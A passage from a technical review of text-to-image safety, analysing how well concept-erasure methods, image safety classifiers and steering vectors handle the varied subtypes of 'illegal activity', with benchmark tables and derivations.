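| Safree | 10.9% | 44% | 8.8% | 75% |
| ESD | 6.3% | 68% | 12.2% | 66% |
| RECE | 6.1% | 69% | 8.5% | 76% |
| Prototypes | 5.5% | 72% | 5.2% | 85% |
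| TRCE | 3.4% | 82% | 5.7% | 84% |

The ESD figure used here for illegal activity is 6.3%, but Cai and colleagues printed 16.7%. They took ESD's results from Chen and colleagues, whose table gives 16.7% for violence and 6.3% for illegal activity. The two tables list the categories in a different order, and Cai and colleagues probably copied the ESD row without rearranging it. With 16.7%, ESD would have removed only 14% of the flagged images, and illegal activity would look uniquely resistant to it. With the original figure, the reduction is 68%, well within the range of 58% to 83% for the other categories.

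Illegal activity still looks somewhat harder to remove than average for most of these methods. Safree has the biggest gap, with a 44% reduction for illegal activity compared with 75% overall. For the prototype method, only harassment had a smaller reduction, at 69%.

The prototype method has the best overall result, but TRCE does better on illegal activity. This may be because TRCE learns what to remove from a list of prompts that can include offences the generator rarely draws by default. Chen and colleagues made the list by asking a language model for 20 synonyms of each unwanted concept and putting them into 15 prompt templates. Another possible reason is that TRCE's edits apply to every prompt, while the prototype method acts only when a prompt comes close to a prototype. Neither team tested these explanations.

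The difference between 3.4% and 5.5% may also be too small to need explaining. Four keywords with 250 images each yield at most 1,000 prompts, so with one image per prompt, the difference is at most 21 images. Results for the same method also vary between studies. For TRCE on illegal activity, Chen and colleagues reported 2.0% and Cai and colleagues reported 3.4%. For hate, they reported 0.9% and 7.8%, respectively.

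It's also unclear how much the illegal-activity prototypes contributed to the 5.5%, because Cai and colleagues pooled the prototypes of all seven categories for this test, and some prototypes overlap across categories. Three hate prototypes concern graffiti or stencils, one violence prototype matches "robber" and "criminal", and several self-harm prototypes match drugs and pills. A prompt about drug use may therefore have triggered a self-harm prototype.

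It is also unclear whether 16 is the right number of prototypes for illegal activity, because Cai and colleagues didn't test other numbers for that concept. They varied the number from 1 to 128 for "sexual" and repeated the test for "shocking". In both cases, removal improved up to about 16 prototypes, where images also matched their prompts less well, and larger numbers recovered some of that match. For illegal activity, more prototypes might have uncovered fraud or arson, or they might have split graffiti into even finer types. Leaving out the five graffiti prototypes and checking whether graffiti came back would have shown how far prototypes for one subtype help remove another.

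### What the detector misses

All the figures in the table depend on Q16, so an image of an offence that Q16 doesn't recognise counts as safe both before and after erasure.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often Q16 flagged images that people had confirmed as risky. It caught 83% of images showing drug crimes and 81% of those showing theft, but only 21% of those showing illegal trade and 30% of those showing other illegal content. These are all subtypes of one broad concept, so an average for the category would hide most of the problem.

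Blind spots of this size can badly distort a measure of erasure. In a set of 100 illegal images, half showing drugs or theft and half showing illegal trade or other offences, Q16 would flag about 41 of the first half and 13 of the second, given average detection rates of 82% and 25%. An erasure method that removed only the drug and theft images would cut the number of flagged images from 54 to 13, a reduction of 76%. A method that removed only the other 50 images would cut it to 41, a reduction of 24%, even though each method removed half of the illegal content.

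The reasons Zhang and colleagues' annotators gave for calling an image risky help explain why some subtypes are harder to detect. For drug crimes, annotators cited visible items such as syringes, pipes or pills in 68% of the annotated samples. The most common reason for theft was a masked or armed person in a shop or similar place, at 33%, and for illegal trade it was a secretive deal in a dark or enclosed setting, at 27%. For other illegal content, no listed reason accounted for more than 8%. A syringe is a fairly dependable sign of drug use, but people talking in a dark alley are a weaker sign of illegal trade because they could be there for many other reasons.

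The prompts for illegal trade, by contrast, are easy to spot. A list of 20 keywords, including "cash", "counterfeit" and "fake IDs", caught 98% of them. That figure overstates how well keywords would work on other prompts, because Zhang and colleagues took the list from the same prompts they tested it on. Still, the prompts describe the offence in fairly uniform words, which suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in the pictures.

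I2P adds to the problem because nearly every stage relies on CLIP. Lexica used it to find the images behind the prompts, Cai and colleagues used it to build the prototypes, and Q16 uses it to grade the results. If CLIP doesn't associate pictures of credit card fraud with crime, such pictures are unlikely to get into the test, and Q16 would probably miss them if they did. A low rate of flagged images on I2P therefore mostly shows that a method removes what CLIP already recognises as illegal.

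Q16 also flags some harmless images, according to Schramowski and colleagues, who used it together with a nudity detector. They estimated that the false-alarm rate was about the same as the flagged rate under their strongest safety setting, which was 6% for illegal activity. Later studies seem to have used a less sensitive setup, since Schramowski and colleagues reported a flagged rate of 34% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this category, compared with 19.4% in the table. But even a 3% false-alarm rate would account for nearly all of TRCE's remaining 3.4% and more than half of the prototype method's 5.5%.

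False alarms also make illegal activity look harder to erase than it is. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, even perfect erasure would only lower the share of images flagged from 19.4% to 3%, a reduction of 85%. For sexual content, which starts at 54.5%, perfect erasure would give a reduction of 94% at the same false-alarm rate.

### Which depictions are left?

A better test would count what remains for each subtype separately. Gong and colleagues did this for nudity, using a detector that distinguishes female from male body parts. On the I2P prompts, it detected 204 female and 56 male body parts in images from the unmodified generator. ESD removed 93% of the female body parts and 77% of the male ones, leaving 15 and 13. RECE removed 96% and 82%, leaving 8 and 10. UCE removed 82% of the female body parts but only 52% of the male ones.

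Gong and colleagues attribute this to the generator drawing almost only women for "nudity", so a method that erases whatever the word produces will mainly erase female nudity. One method they tested, Selective Amnesia, instead removed proportionally more male nudity. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that erasing a broad concept can remove its typical depiction more thoroughly than a less typical one. If the same holds for illegal activity, graffiti and drug use would disappear first and fraud would remain.

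Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this. They applied nine methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and didn't rely on Q16 for grading. Instead, a vision-language model received a description of the risky elements to look for in each image, and it was right about 92% of the risky images on average. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of its two images was risky. Here are some of the results for illegal activity:

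| Method | Prompts with a risky image |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7% |
| TRCE | 40.1% |
| Safree | 34.1% |
| RECE | 29.4% |
| MACE | 15.3% |

TRCE was the best method for illegal activity on I2P, but here it did worse than both Safree and RECE. Poor handling of TRCE probably doesn't explain this, because four of its developers also worked on this benchmark. However, the comparison wasn't quite even, because Zhang and colleagues used the published version of TRCE unchanged but gave Safree, RECE and MACE keywords for each category. MACE, which retrains the generator, removed the most illegal activity but also damaged ordinary images the most, and those images matched their prompts clearly less well than before.

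The percentages can't be compared directly with those for I2P, because these prompts describe offences much more explicitly and each one had two chances to produce a risky image. But the change in ranking is a good reason not to treat TRCE's 3.4% as a general measure of how completely it removes illegal activity.

Even this test covered only theft and drug crimes, the two subtypes that Q16 recognises well. Zhang and colleagues excluded illegal trade and other illegal content because existing methods target images with explicit risky elements. Their prompts include forged banknotes, fake tickets and fake IDs, but they didn't measure whether any of the nine methods removes them.

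## Do classifiers recognise depictions unlike those they learned from?

A good average score can hide a classifier's failure on part of a concept. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images of illegal activity, of which 800 show graffiti and 200 show forged banknotes. A classifier catches 95% of the graffiti and 30% of the banknotes, or 760 + 60 = 820 images. Its overall recall is 82%, even though it misses 140 of the 200 banknotes.

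Overall recall also changes with the mix of images. If half of the images showed banknotes, the same classifier would catch only 62.5% of them all. On a platform where forgeries make up a higher proportion of images than in the test set, the classifier would catch a smaller share overall than it did in the test.

### Failures hidden within a label

Researchers call this problem hidden stratification, and much of the work on it comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the example of a "lung cancer" label, which covers both solid and subsolid tumours, whether they are in the centre of the lung or near its edge. The study found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

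It measured these differences in three ways. Schema completion means labelling the missing subsets and measuring performance on each one. In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in the mistakes. Algorithmic measurement uses a program to group similar images when nobody has labelled the subsets.

Missing labels are a common obstacle. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which a medical model fails don't always match the information developers have. Safety datasets are also missing labels. UnsafeBench, for example, records each image's harm category and source, but not whether the image shows arson or fraud.

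Grouping images by their embeddings needs no labels, but the group a developer is looking for may not form a cluster. This is because training pushes networks to ignore differences that don't matter for their task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes. For example, a safety classifier that had learned nothing about forgery could place forged banknotes among harmless pictures of paper.

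In hidden stratification, a classifier does worse on some subtypes of a class, though the training images may include all of them. Subpopulation shift is the harder case, where the test contains subtypes missing from the training images. *BREEDS* (2020) built tests for this shift from ImageNet by training and testing models on different subclasses of the same broad class. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others.

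Models performed much worse on the new subclasses, even when trained with methods meant to make them more robust, but people were not significantly affected. The unfamiliar pictures were still recognisable as members of the class, so the models had learned something narrower than the class.

Training on graffiti and testing on banknotes follows the same design, but the result may not carry over. That shift should be harder, because graffiti and a forged banknote look almost nothing alike, whereas two breeds of dog share legs, fur and a muzzle. But many safety classifiers start from CLIP or a vision-language model whose training data already included many banknotes, so they may only have to learn that forgery counts as unsafe.

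### From photographs to generated images

UnsafeBench tests how classifiers handle a change of source, from web images to AI-generated ones. Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B for web images and Lexica for generated ones, then labelled the 12,932 results. They dropped 2,786 that they couldn't judge, such as blurry pictures, which left about 10,000 images in 11 categories. They dropped 29% of the Lexica images and 13% of those from LAION-5B, so the generated images in the test are more legible than the generated images they first collected.

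Only four of the eight classifiers compared cover illegal activity: Q16, OpenAI's GPT-4V and two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The three vision-language models answered three differently worded prompts for each image, and the majority answer was taken as the verdict. Across all categories, GPT-4V had an F1 score of 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether the image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when it included a definition of unsafe content.

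These are the F1 scores for illegal activity. The last row is the calculated score for a hypothetical filter that flags every image.

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.897 | 0.701 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.687 |
| Q16 | 0.681 | 0.497 | 0.571 |
| LLaVA | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| Flagging everything | 0.718 | 0.664 | 0.686 |

GPT-4V and Q16 both scored almost 0.2 lower on generated images, while LLaVA scored slightly higher. InstructBLIP's scores are within 0.004 of the last row in every column, so it probably flagged nearly everything. In that case, its small drop reflects the share of unsafe images in each collection and doesn't measure how well it generalises.

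F1 penalises excessive flagging only lightly when about half the images are unsafe, as they are here. Q16 and LLaVA therefore aren't necessarily worse than a filter that blocks everything (last row), even though they scored below it. On a real platform, where most images are harmless, such a filter would be useless.

The share of unsafe images also differs between the two collections, at 56% for web images and 50% for generated ones. To see how much this matters, let p be that share, r the recall and f the share of safe images that the classifier wrongly flags. Then:

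F1 = 2rp / (rp + f(1 − p) + p)

F1 and p together limit the possible values of recall. If Q16 flags unsafe images at least as often as safe ones, f lies between 0 and r, and recall must be between 52% and 87% on web images and between 33% and 50% on generated ones. These ranges don't overlap, so Q16 missed a larger share of the unsafe images when they were AI-generated.

Training data probably explains part of the difference between sources. For sexual images, NSFW_Detector, which was trained on real images, fell from 0.783 on web images to 0.678 on generated ones. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815, even though the generated set had a smaller share of unsafe images.

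For illegal activity, the two collections could also differ in the types of offence they show. Both used the same keywords, but a search for burglary might return news photographs in one collection and hooded fantasy thieves in the other. Some keywords may also have produced many more usable images in one collection. Without labels for type of offence, Q16's loss cannot be divided between source, style and offence.

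All four classifiers had lower F1 scores on hate than on illegal activity. On hate, GPT-4V scored 0.423 and Q16 scored 0.533. But only 16% of the images in the hate category were unsafe, compared with 52% for illegal activity, and a low share of unsafe images lowers F1.

Qu and colleagues also report error rates for hate, which allow a fairer comparison with illegal activity. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. At the same error rates, if 52% of the images were unsafe, F1 for hate would be about 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.75 for Q16. Their F1 scores on illegal activity were 0.780 and 0.571. GPT-4V handled the two categories about equally well, while Q16 did considerably worse on illegal activity.

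### Oil paintings and grids

To find out what made generated images difficult to classify, Qu and colleagues embedded misclassified sexual and violent images with CLIP, clustered them and looked at the image nearest each cluster's centre. Many of the generated images had an artistic style, and many were grids of smaller pictures.

Qu and colleagues then added these features to real photographs. They began with 40 unsafe photographs that classifiers had labelled correctly. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector had judged the sexual ones, and Q16 the violent ones. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to turn each photograph into an oil painting at six strengths, and also rebuilt each one as 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids of pictures. After they removed cases where the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variants remained.

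The classifiers generally got worse as the style became stronger and the grids larger. This test isolates style better than any other in the study because the subject stays the same, but it is very small. One photograph out of 17 accounts for 6 percentage points, and each classifier was shown only the photographs from its own category.

Accuracy also started at 100% by design, because the originals included only images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Almost any change to the images would have lowered accuracy, so its steady decline with increasing strength is better evidence than the fact that it fell.

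The test did not include illegal activity. Style may matter more in that category, because small objects such as syringes and banknotes can lose their detail when painted. It may also matter less, since a painted robbery still shows a masked man and a till.

### Newer guard models on the same images

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026) reports UnsafeBench results for several models released after the benchmark. Each model received OpenAI's content policy in its prompt and had to decide only whether an image was safe. The scores below are F1, from 0 to 1. The InstructBLIP figures come from the original benchmark.

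| Model | Type | Illegal activity | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Guard model | 0.115 | 0.227 |
| QwenGuard-7B | Guard model | 0.252 | 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | General | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Guard model | 0.532 | 0.473 |
| GLM-4V-9B | General | 0.677 | 0.565 |
| InstructBLIP | General | 0.687 | 0.559 |

A filter that flagged everything would score 0.686 on illegal activity. None of these models clearly beats that, though one version of SafeGuard-VL, the model the paper introduces, does, scoring 0.729.

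The guard models' problem is low recall. If the test had the same share of unsafe images as the full benchmark, the formula above implies that Llama Guard caught about 6% of the unsafe images of illegal activity, QwenGuard between 14% and 17%, and ShieldGemma 2 between 36% and 54%. These ranges again assume that a model flags unsafe images at least as often as safe ones.

Recall could be this low even if the models recognise what is in the picture. QwenGuard comes from the LlavaGuard project, whose policy has a category for criminal planning, which is narrower than illegal activity. A model that has learned this rule could recognise graffiti and still call it safe. ShieldGemma also has its own list of harms. The prompt contained OpenAI's policy, but a model trained on one set of rules may not fully switch to another.

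Llama Guard's score may depend heavily on how researchers run it. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of 0 for the vision version of Llama Guard 3 on images from LlavaGuard's dataset. In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured 0.43 on the same dataset. Its developers designed this version to check conversations about images, and it doesn't usually receive images alone.

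These comparisons also don't show what the best current models can do. The general models in the table have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the most recent large models in the other two papers are Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A frontier model from late 2026 could do much better on the same images.

### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

A classifier often does best on the dataset its developers built. Comparing it with a general model on both that dataset and outside images helps show how much of its advantage carries over. If the general model also does worse on the outside images, they may simply be harder.

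Qu and colleagues trained several classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench and tested them on the remaining 20% and on five outside datasets. The classifiers included PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on the same images, and a set of small neural networks that use CLIP embeddings.

SafeVision, Xu and colleagues' guard model, is a third example. It is a version of InternVL2.5, an open vision-language model, fine-tuned on more than 500,000 images in ten categories, including "safe". QwenGuard is the fourth.

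| Classifier | Compared with | Lead on own dataset | Lead on outside images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP networks | GPT-4V | 14.2 | −7.8 |
| PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| SafeVision-8B | GPT-4o | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| QwenGuard-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5 | 1.9 |

In every row, most or all of the lead disappears on outside images. These images come from the five other datasets for the first two rows and from UnsafeBench for the last two. Leads are in points out of 100, but the measure varies by row (for example, F1 in the first two and accuracy in the third), so comparisons work best within a row.

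The specialised classifiers seem to have learned a good deal about their own datasets that doesn't apply elsewhere. Some of this could be about depictions, but some is certainly about labelling rules. For example, in the Socio-Moral Image Database, one of the five outside datasets, "unsafe" means that people gave a picture a low moral rating. The CLIP networks scored 0.859 on UnsafeBench but 0.365 on this database.

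How a classifier uses CLIP also affects how well it generalises. Besides the networks, Qu and colleagues trained a version that tunes text embeddings, as Q16 does. It did worse on UnsafeBench, at 0.687, but better on the outside datasets, averaging 0.802 compared with 0.752.

On the outside self-harm dataset, nearly all of which shows hanging, the networks caught about 67% of the images and the tuned text embeddings about 94%, even though both had learned from the same training images. These figures are recall, which can be calculated from F1 because the dataset contains only unsafe images and precision is therefore always 1. The text embeddings may have done better because they started from words, or the networks may have fitted the training images too closely. A classifier that flags too much would also score well, because there are no safe images for it to flag by mistake.

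SafeVision's results on its own dataset probably make unusual depictions look easier to recognise than they are. Xu and colleagues collected candidates from a large web dataset with an image classifier, then kept an image only if four vision-language models all agreed that it belonged to its category. This is a sensible way to remove wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled images that are hard to recognise. If one of the four models failed to recognise a picture of credit card fraud as a crime, the picture went into neither the training set nor the test set.

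They also varied the source of the training images. A small version of InternVL2.5 scored 36.9% on SafeVision's test before any safety training, 73.4% after training on LlavaGuard's images, and 91.8% after training on SafeVision's own. Training on one collection clearly helped on the other. LlavaGuard's dataset has only about 5,000 images and uses different categories, so the remaining gap of 18 points has at least two possible causes.

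### Harm categories missing from training

Some developers go further and test a guard model on harm categories it wasn't trained on. Xu and colleagues chose eight for SafeVision: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. For each category, they gave the model a written definition and four text examples, each describing an imaginary picture and giving the correct verdict with a reason.

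SafeVision performed about as well as GPT-4o and the larger InternVL2.5, and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their varied training questions. Each training image comes with six tasks, including one in which the correct category is missing from the policy and the model has to decline to answer. This should discourage the model from memorising a fixed list of categories.

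However, most of the eight categories were not really new. SafeVision's training policy already lists alcohol, drugs and guns under weapons and substance abuse, bullying under hate, and fires under disasters. Blood probably appears in many of its pictures of violence. Gambling and cults are the clearest examples of new categories. For the other six, the test mainly shows that SafeVision can apply a new label to familiar kinds of picture.

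The SafeVision model with 2 billion parameters did poorly on the new categories and tended to use the categories from its training even when the prompt defined others. The model with 8 billion parameters improved as the number of examples rose to four, then got worse with more. Written examples can therefore help a guard model with an unfamiliar category, but only if the model is capable enough to use them.

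Xu and colleagues also built a second dataset with 15 categories, some of which have no counterpart in the training set, such as identity cards and rude gestures. SafeVision was right on 91.3% of these images and GPT-4o on 75.8%. Llama Guard 3 flagged nothing, so its F1 was 0, and its 47.5% accuracy came entirely from the harmless images, which make up just under half of the dataset.

Yu and colleagues designed ProGuard, a guard model, to detect when an unsafe image fits none of the categories in its policy. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 87,000 examples using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. About 28,000 examples were images alone, and the rest were text or text with an image.

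During training, categories were randomly deleted from the list in the prompt. The model had to choose the correct category if it was still on the list, and otherwise recognise that it was missing and suggest a name for the harm. The reward for a name depended on how similar its text embedding was to those of a set of synonyms for the correct category.

Yu and colleagues deleted half of the categories at random for the test. The next table shows the results for images. The first two columns give F1 scores for detecting that the right category was missing, and the last two give the average naming score, rescaled to 0–100.

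| Model | Noticing: ProGuard's categories | Noticing: LlavaGuard's categories | Naming: ProGuard's categories | Naming: LlavaGuard's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 0.576 | 0.669 | 18.8 | 6.0 |
| ProGuard-3B | 0.536 | 0.532 | 26.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.484 | 0.571 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.194 | 4.6 | 13.3 |

ProGuard-7B was best at detecting when an image's category was missing. Gemini and GPT-4o mini tended to assign such images to one of the remaining categories. Putting an image of a forged banknote in the wrong category is fairly harmless if the filter still blocks it.

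Naming the categories was much harder. ProGuard's scores fell sharply on LlavaGuard's categories, whose synonyms were not used in its training, and Gemini did better there. A name scores zero unless it is quite similar to one of the synonyms, so a low average can include some sensible answers.

The test also doesn't measure whether ProGuard recognises unfamiliar pictures. Yu and colleagues deleted categories from the prompt but left images of those harms in the training data, so the model had already learned that they were unsafe. In the banknote example, this would mean training a classifier on forged banknotes and then removing the word "counterfeiting" from its instructions.

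Another of their experiments suggests that training on text about a harm cannot replace training on images of it. They trained models on 60,000 examples with different proportions of text, images and combinations of the two. When only 10,000 of the examples were images, the model failed almost completely at judging whether images were safe. When the three types were split equally, with 20,000 examples each, it did well. The finding is surprising because Qwen2.5-VL had already learned a lot about images before this training, and it may partly reflect the particular training method.

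### Different pictures within one category

Results for separate kinds of picture within a category are closer to the banknote question. Xu and colleagues tested models on three outside datasets that all belong to weapons and substance abuse: one of cigarettes (395 images), one of gunmen (1,310) and one of weapons (89). These are the accuracies:

| Model | Cigarettes | Gunmen | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
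| SafeVision-8B | 97.0% | 72.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 72.1% | 82.8% |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 91.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

LlavaGuard did well on cigarettes and failed completely on weapons. Xu and colleagues' overview of LlavaGuard's dataset lists weapons and substance abuse as a single category. LlavaGuard therefore missed whole groups of pictures in a category it had learned, although Xu and colleagues describe the result as poor performance on unseen categories. An average over the category could easily have hidden the failure on weapons.

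Unfamiliar pictures may explain the result, but a score of exactly zero suggests something systematic, such as a rule that allows weapons unless the picture promotes their use. The test counted any gun or knife as unsafe. SafeVision has an advantage here because its developers wrote the test's rule for their own model.

Much less data is available for illegal activity itself. SafeVision has a crime category that uses the same ten example offences as UnsafeBench. This category provided 1,351 of the roughly 525,000 training images, or about 0.3%. On the test, SafeVision and GPT-4o each had a recall of 71% (22 of 31 images). With so few images, SafeVision's true recall could plausibly be between 53% and 84%. Xu and colleagues don't break the result down by offence.

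UnsafeBench, the March 2026 comparison, SafeVision and ProGuard leave the main question open because none of them trains a classifier on some subtypes of illegal activity and tests it on another. The nearest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' finding that Q16 recognises drug crimes far more often than illegal trade. This may be because Q16's training images included little illegal trade, or because illegal trade is hard to recognise however many examples a classifier has seen.

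A direct test would have to distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could train one classifier on theft, drug crime, vandalism and arson, and a second on the same number of images covering those offences and counterfeiting. Both would then judge the same forged and genuine banknotes. If the second classifier did much better, the first had failed to generalise. If both did badly, the banknotes were hard to judge from a picture. Repeating this with each offence left out in turn would show which offences help a classifier recognise which others.

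Existing datasets could supply some of the material. ProGuard's categories already separate financial fraud, illegal trade, drugs, and violent and property crime. UnsafeBench is probably too small. Its 448 unsafe images of illegal activity would come to about 45 per offence if spread evenly over ten offences. A recall of 70% measured on 45 images has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points would take more than 300 images of each offence.

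## Can one steering direction cover a concept with many depictions?

One steering direction can cover a broad concept if the directions for its subtypes point roughly the same way. If they don't, their average matches none of them well. An engineer can make up for this by steering harder, but that also changes unrelated parts of the picture.

### What averaging does

Suppose a concept has K subtypes, each with its own steering direction, u₁ to u_K, scaled to length 1. Suppose also that any two of these directions have the same cosine similarity, ρ. An engineer who trains on equal numbers of examples from each subtype gets roughly their mean:

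m = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K) / K

To see how well m matches the first subtype, multiply the two. The term u₁ · u₁ is 1, and each of the other K − 1 terms is ρ:

u₁ · m = (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

The squared length of m is the average of all K² products between the directions. K of these products equal 1 and the other K(K − 1) equal ρ, which gives the same expression again:

|m|² = (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Dividing u₁ · m by the length of m gives the cosine:

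cos(u₁, m) = √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

Here are some values:

| Similarity between subtypes (ρ) | 2 subtypes | 5 subtypes | 23 subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

As the number of subtypes grows, the cosine falls towards √ρ. We can picture each subtype's direction as a part it shares with the others, perhaps something like "crime", plus a part of its own. Averaging over many subtypes keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest.

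An engineer can still steer when the cosine is low by raising the strength α, but this also moves the activation further in other directions. With five unrelated subtypes, adding m moves an activation only 0.2 along the graffiti direction. Moving it by 1 takes α = 5, which also moves it by 1 along each of the other four directions. The total movement perpendicular to the graffiti direction is then 2, twice the movement along it. With ρ = 0.5, α = 1.67 is enough, and the perpendicular movement is only 0.82.

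Training sets often contain far more of one subtype than of the others, so the mean difference points mostly towards that subtype. Suppose there are three unrelated subtypes, with graffiti making up 80% of the examples and the other two 10% each. If every difference has length 1, the mean has length √(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.81, so its cosine is 0.8/0.81 ≈ 0.98 with graffiti and 0.1/0.81 ≈ 0.12 with each of the others. Even with equal numbers of examples, subtypes can have unequal weights because some differences are longer than others. If an explosion changes the activations four times as much as a forged ticket does, each explosion counts four times as much in the mean.

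The same algebra covers a subtype that is missing from training. If its cosine with each of the K training subtypes is also ρ, then:

cos(u_new, m) = ρ / √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

With four training subtypes and ρ = 0.5, the missing subtype has a cosine of 0.63 with the mean, compared with 0.79 for the four in training. With ρ = 0, its cosine is 0, and collecting more examples of the other four doesn't change that. So how well the steering direction covers forged banknotes depends mostly on ρ. None of the studies below measured ρ for subtypes of illegal activity, but several provide indirect evidence.

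### Agreement between examples in language models

The most careful measurements of agreement come from language models and cover only text. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, such as accepting changes to its own goals. Each behaviour had multiple-choice questions with one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. For each behaviour, they averaged 250 activation differences into a steering vector, then used 500 other questions to measure how much the vector raised the model's preference for the matching answer.

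Steering helped on average, but it pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun and colleagues calculated the cosine between each training difference and the average of all the differences. Behaviours with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. This is the cosine from the derivation above, with single examples in place of subtypes.

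*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer version of this work, also compares the length of each steering vector with the lengths of the differences it was computed from. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the vector was short relative to those differences, as the formula for |m| predicts when the differences point in different directions.

More data of the same sort would probably not have helped. For most behaviours, a vector from 150 examples already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. The vectors for hard-to-steer behaviours needed more examples to converge, and the mean they converged on steered badly. Similarly, adding more pictures with the same mix of graffiti and drug sales would still give an average of the two, only a more precise one.

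But agreement between the differences does not guarantee good steering. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Putting an instruction in front of the questions made the differences agree much more. With some of these prompts, a vector made from ten examples had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours, yet the resulting vectors steered no better than the others. The shared instruction probably accounts for much of the agreement. Image prompts written from one template could have the same problem. If every unsafe prompt contains the word "illegal", the differences may agree because of that word, whatever the pictures show.

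A low cosine between two vectors also doesn't prove that they have different effects. Vectors from the seven prompt types had cosines as low as 0.07 with one another, although they came from the same questions and performed about equally well. The geometry above is a rough guide, because the later layers of a network can turn different activations into similar outputs. Two subtypes with nearly unrelated directions might therefore still respond to the same steering vector.

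In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception. They found no link between how well separated the training examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). They measured separation by how strongly the example answers expressed the behaviour, while Braun measured angles between activations. Both findings can be true despite the apparent conflict, because examples can contrast very clearly while their activations point in many directions.

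Bas and Novak also found that as they raised the steering strength α, the behaviour became more pronounced up to a point and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent. This limits how far raising α can compensate for a poorly matched direction.

### What pooling costs an image generator

Safe Latent Diffusion, the negative-guidance method described earlier, steers away from one text with twenty terms drawn from seven harm categories. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested whether this pooled text works as well as a text about one category. They took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and steered the generator away from different texts. A nudity detector, NudeNet, judged the images for the sexual prompts, and Q16 judged those for the violent ones. These are the flagged rates for two versions of Stable Diffusion (SD):

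| Steering away from | SD 1.5, sexual prompts | SD 1.5, violent prompts | SD 3, sexual prompts | SD 3, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | 7.8% | 33.0% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 50.2% | 30.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 24.0% |

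On the older generator, steering away from sexual content removed nearly all the nudity, while steering away from illegal activity removed almost none. Combining all seven unwanted categories in the steering text removed only about a quarter, so adding more concepts made steering much weaker against nudity.

Pooling raised the flagged rate far less on violent prompts, from 6.2% to 13.6%. Texts about other categories already lowered the rate on these prompts, and even the text about sexual content halved it, so violence seems to share more with the other categories than nudity does. The default list also leans towards violence, with terms such as "brutality", "cruelty", "blood" and "weapons", and has only a few terms about sex. In the derivation, a subtype with a large share of the examples has a similar advantage.

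To see how much the word list mattered, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with only the seven category names. Pooling still raised the flagged rate from 12.2% to 42.9% on sexual prompts and from 12.2% to 14.2% on violent ones. The unequal number of terms therefore can't fully explain the results, though "self-harm" and "disturbing content" may support "violence" more than they do "sexual content". The two detectors could also contribute, because Q16 responds to many kinds of harm and NudeNet only to exposed bodies.

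The pattern also appeared in Safree, which shifts the prompt's embedding instead of the noise prediction. On sexual prompts, Safree cut the flagged rate from 67.2% to 32.6% when it used sexual terms alone, but only to 63.0% when it used terms from all categories.

Xiang and colleagues argue that a mismatched direction can make things worse, because steering away from hate raised the flagged rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%. The increase was 26 images out of 500, and the same direction barely changed the rate on Stable Diffusion 3. The evidence that a mismatched direction fails to help is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

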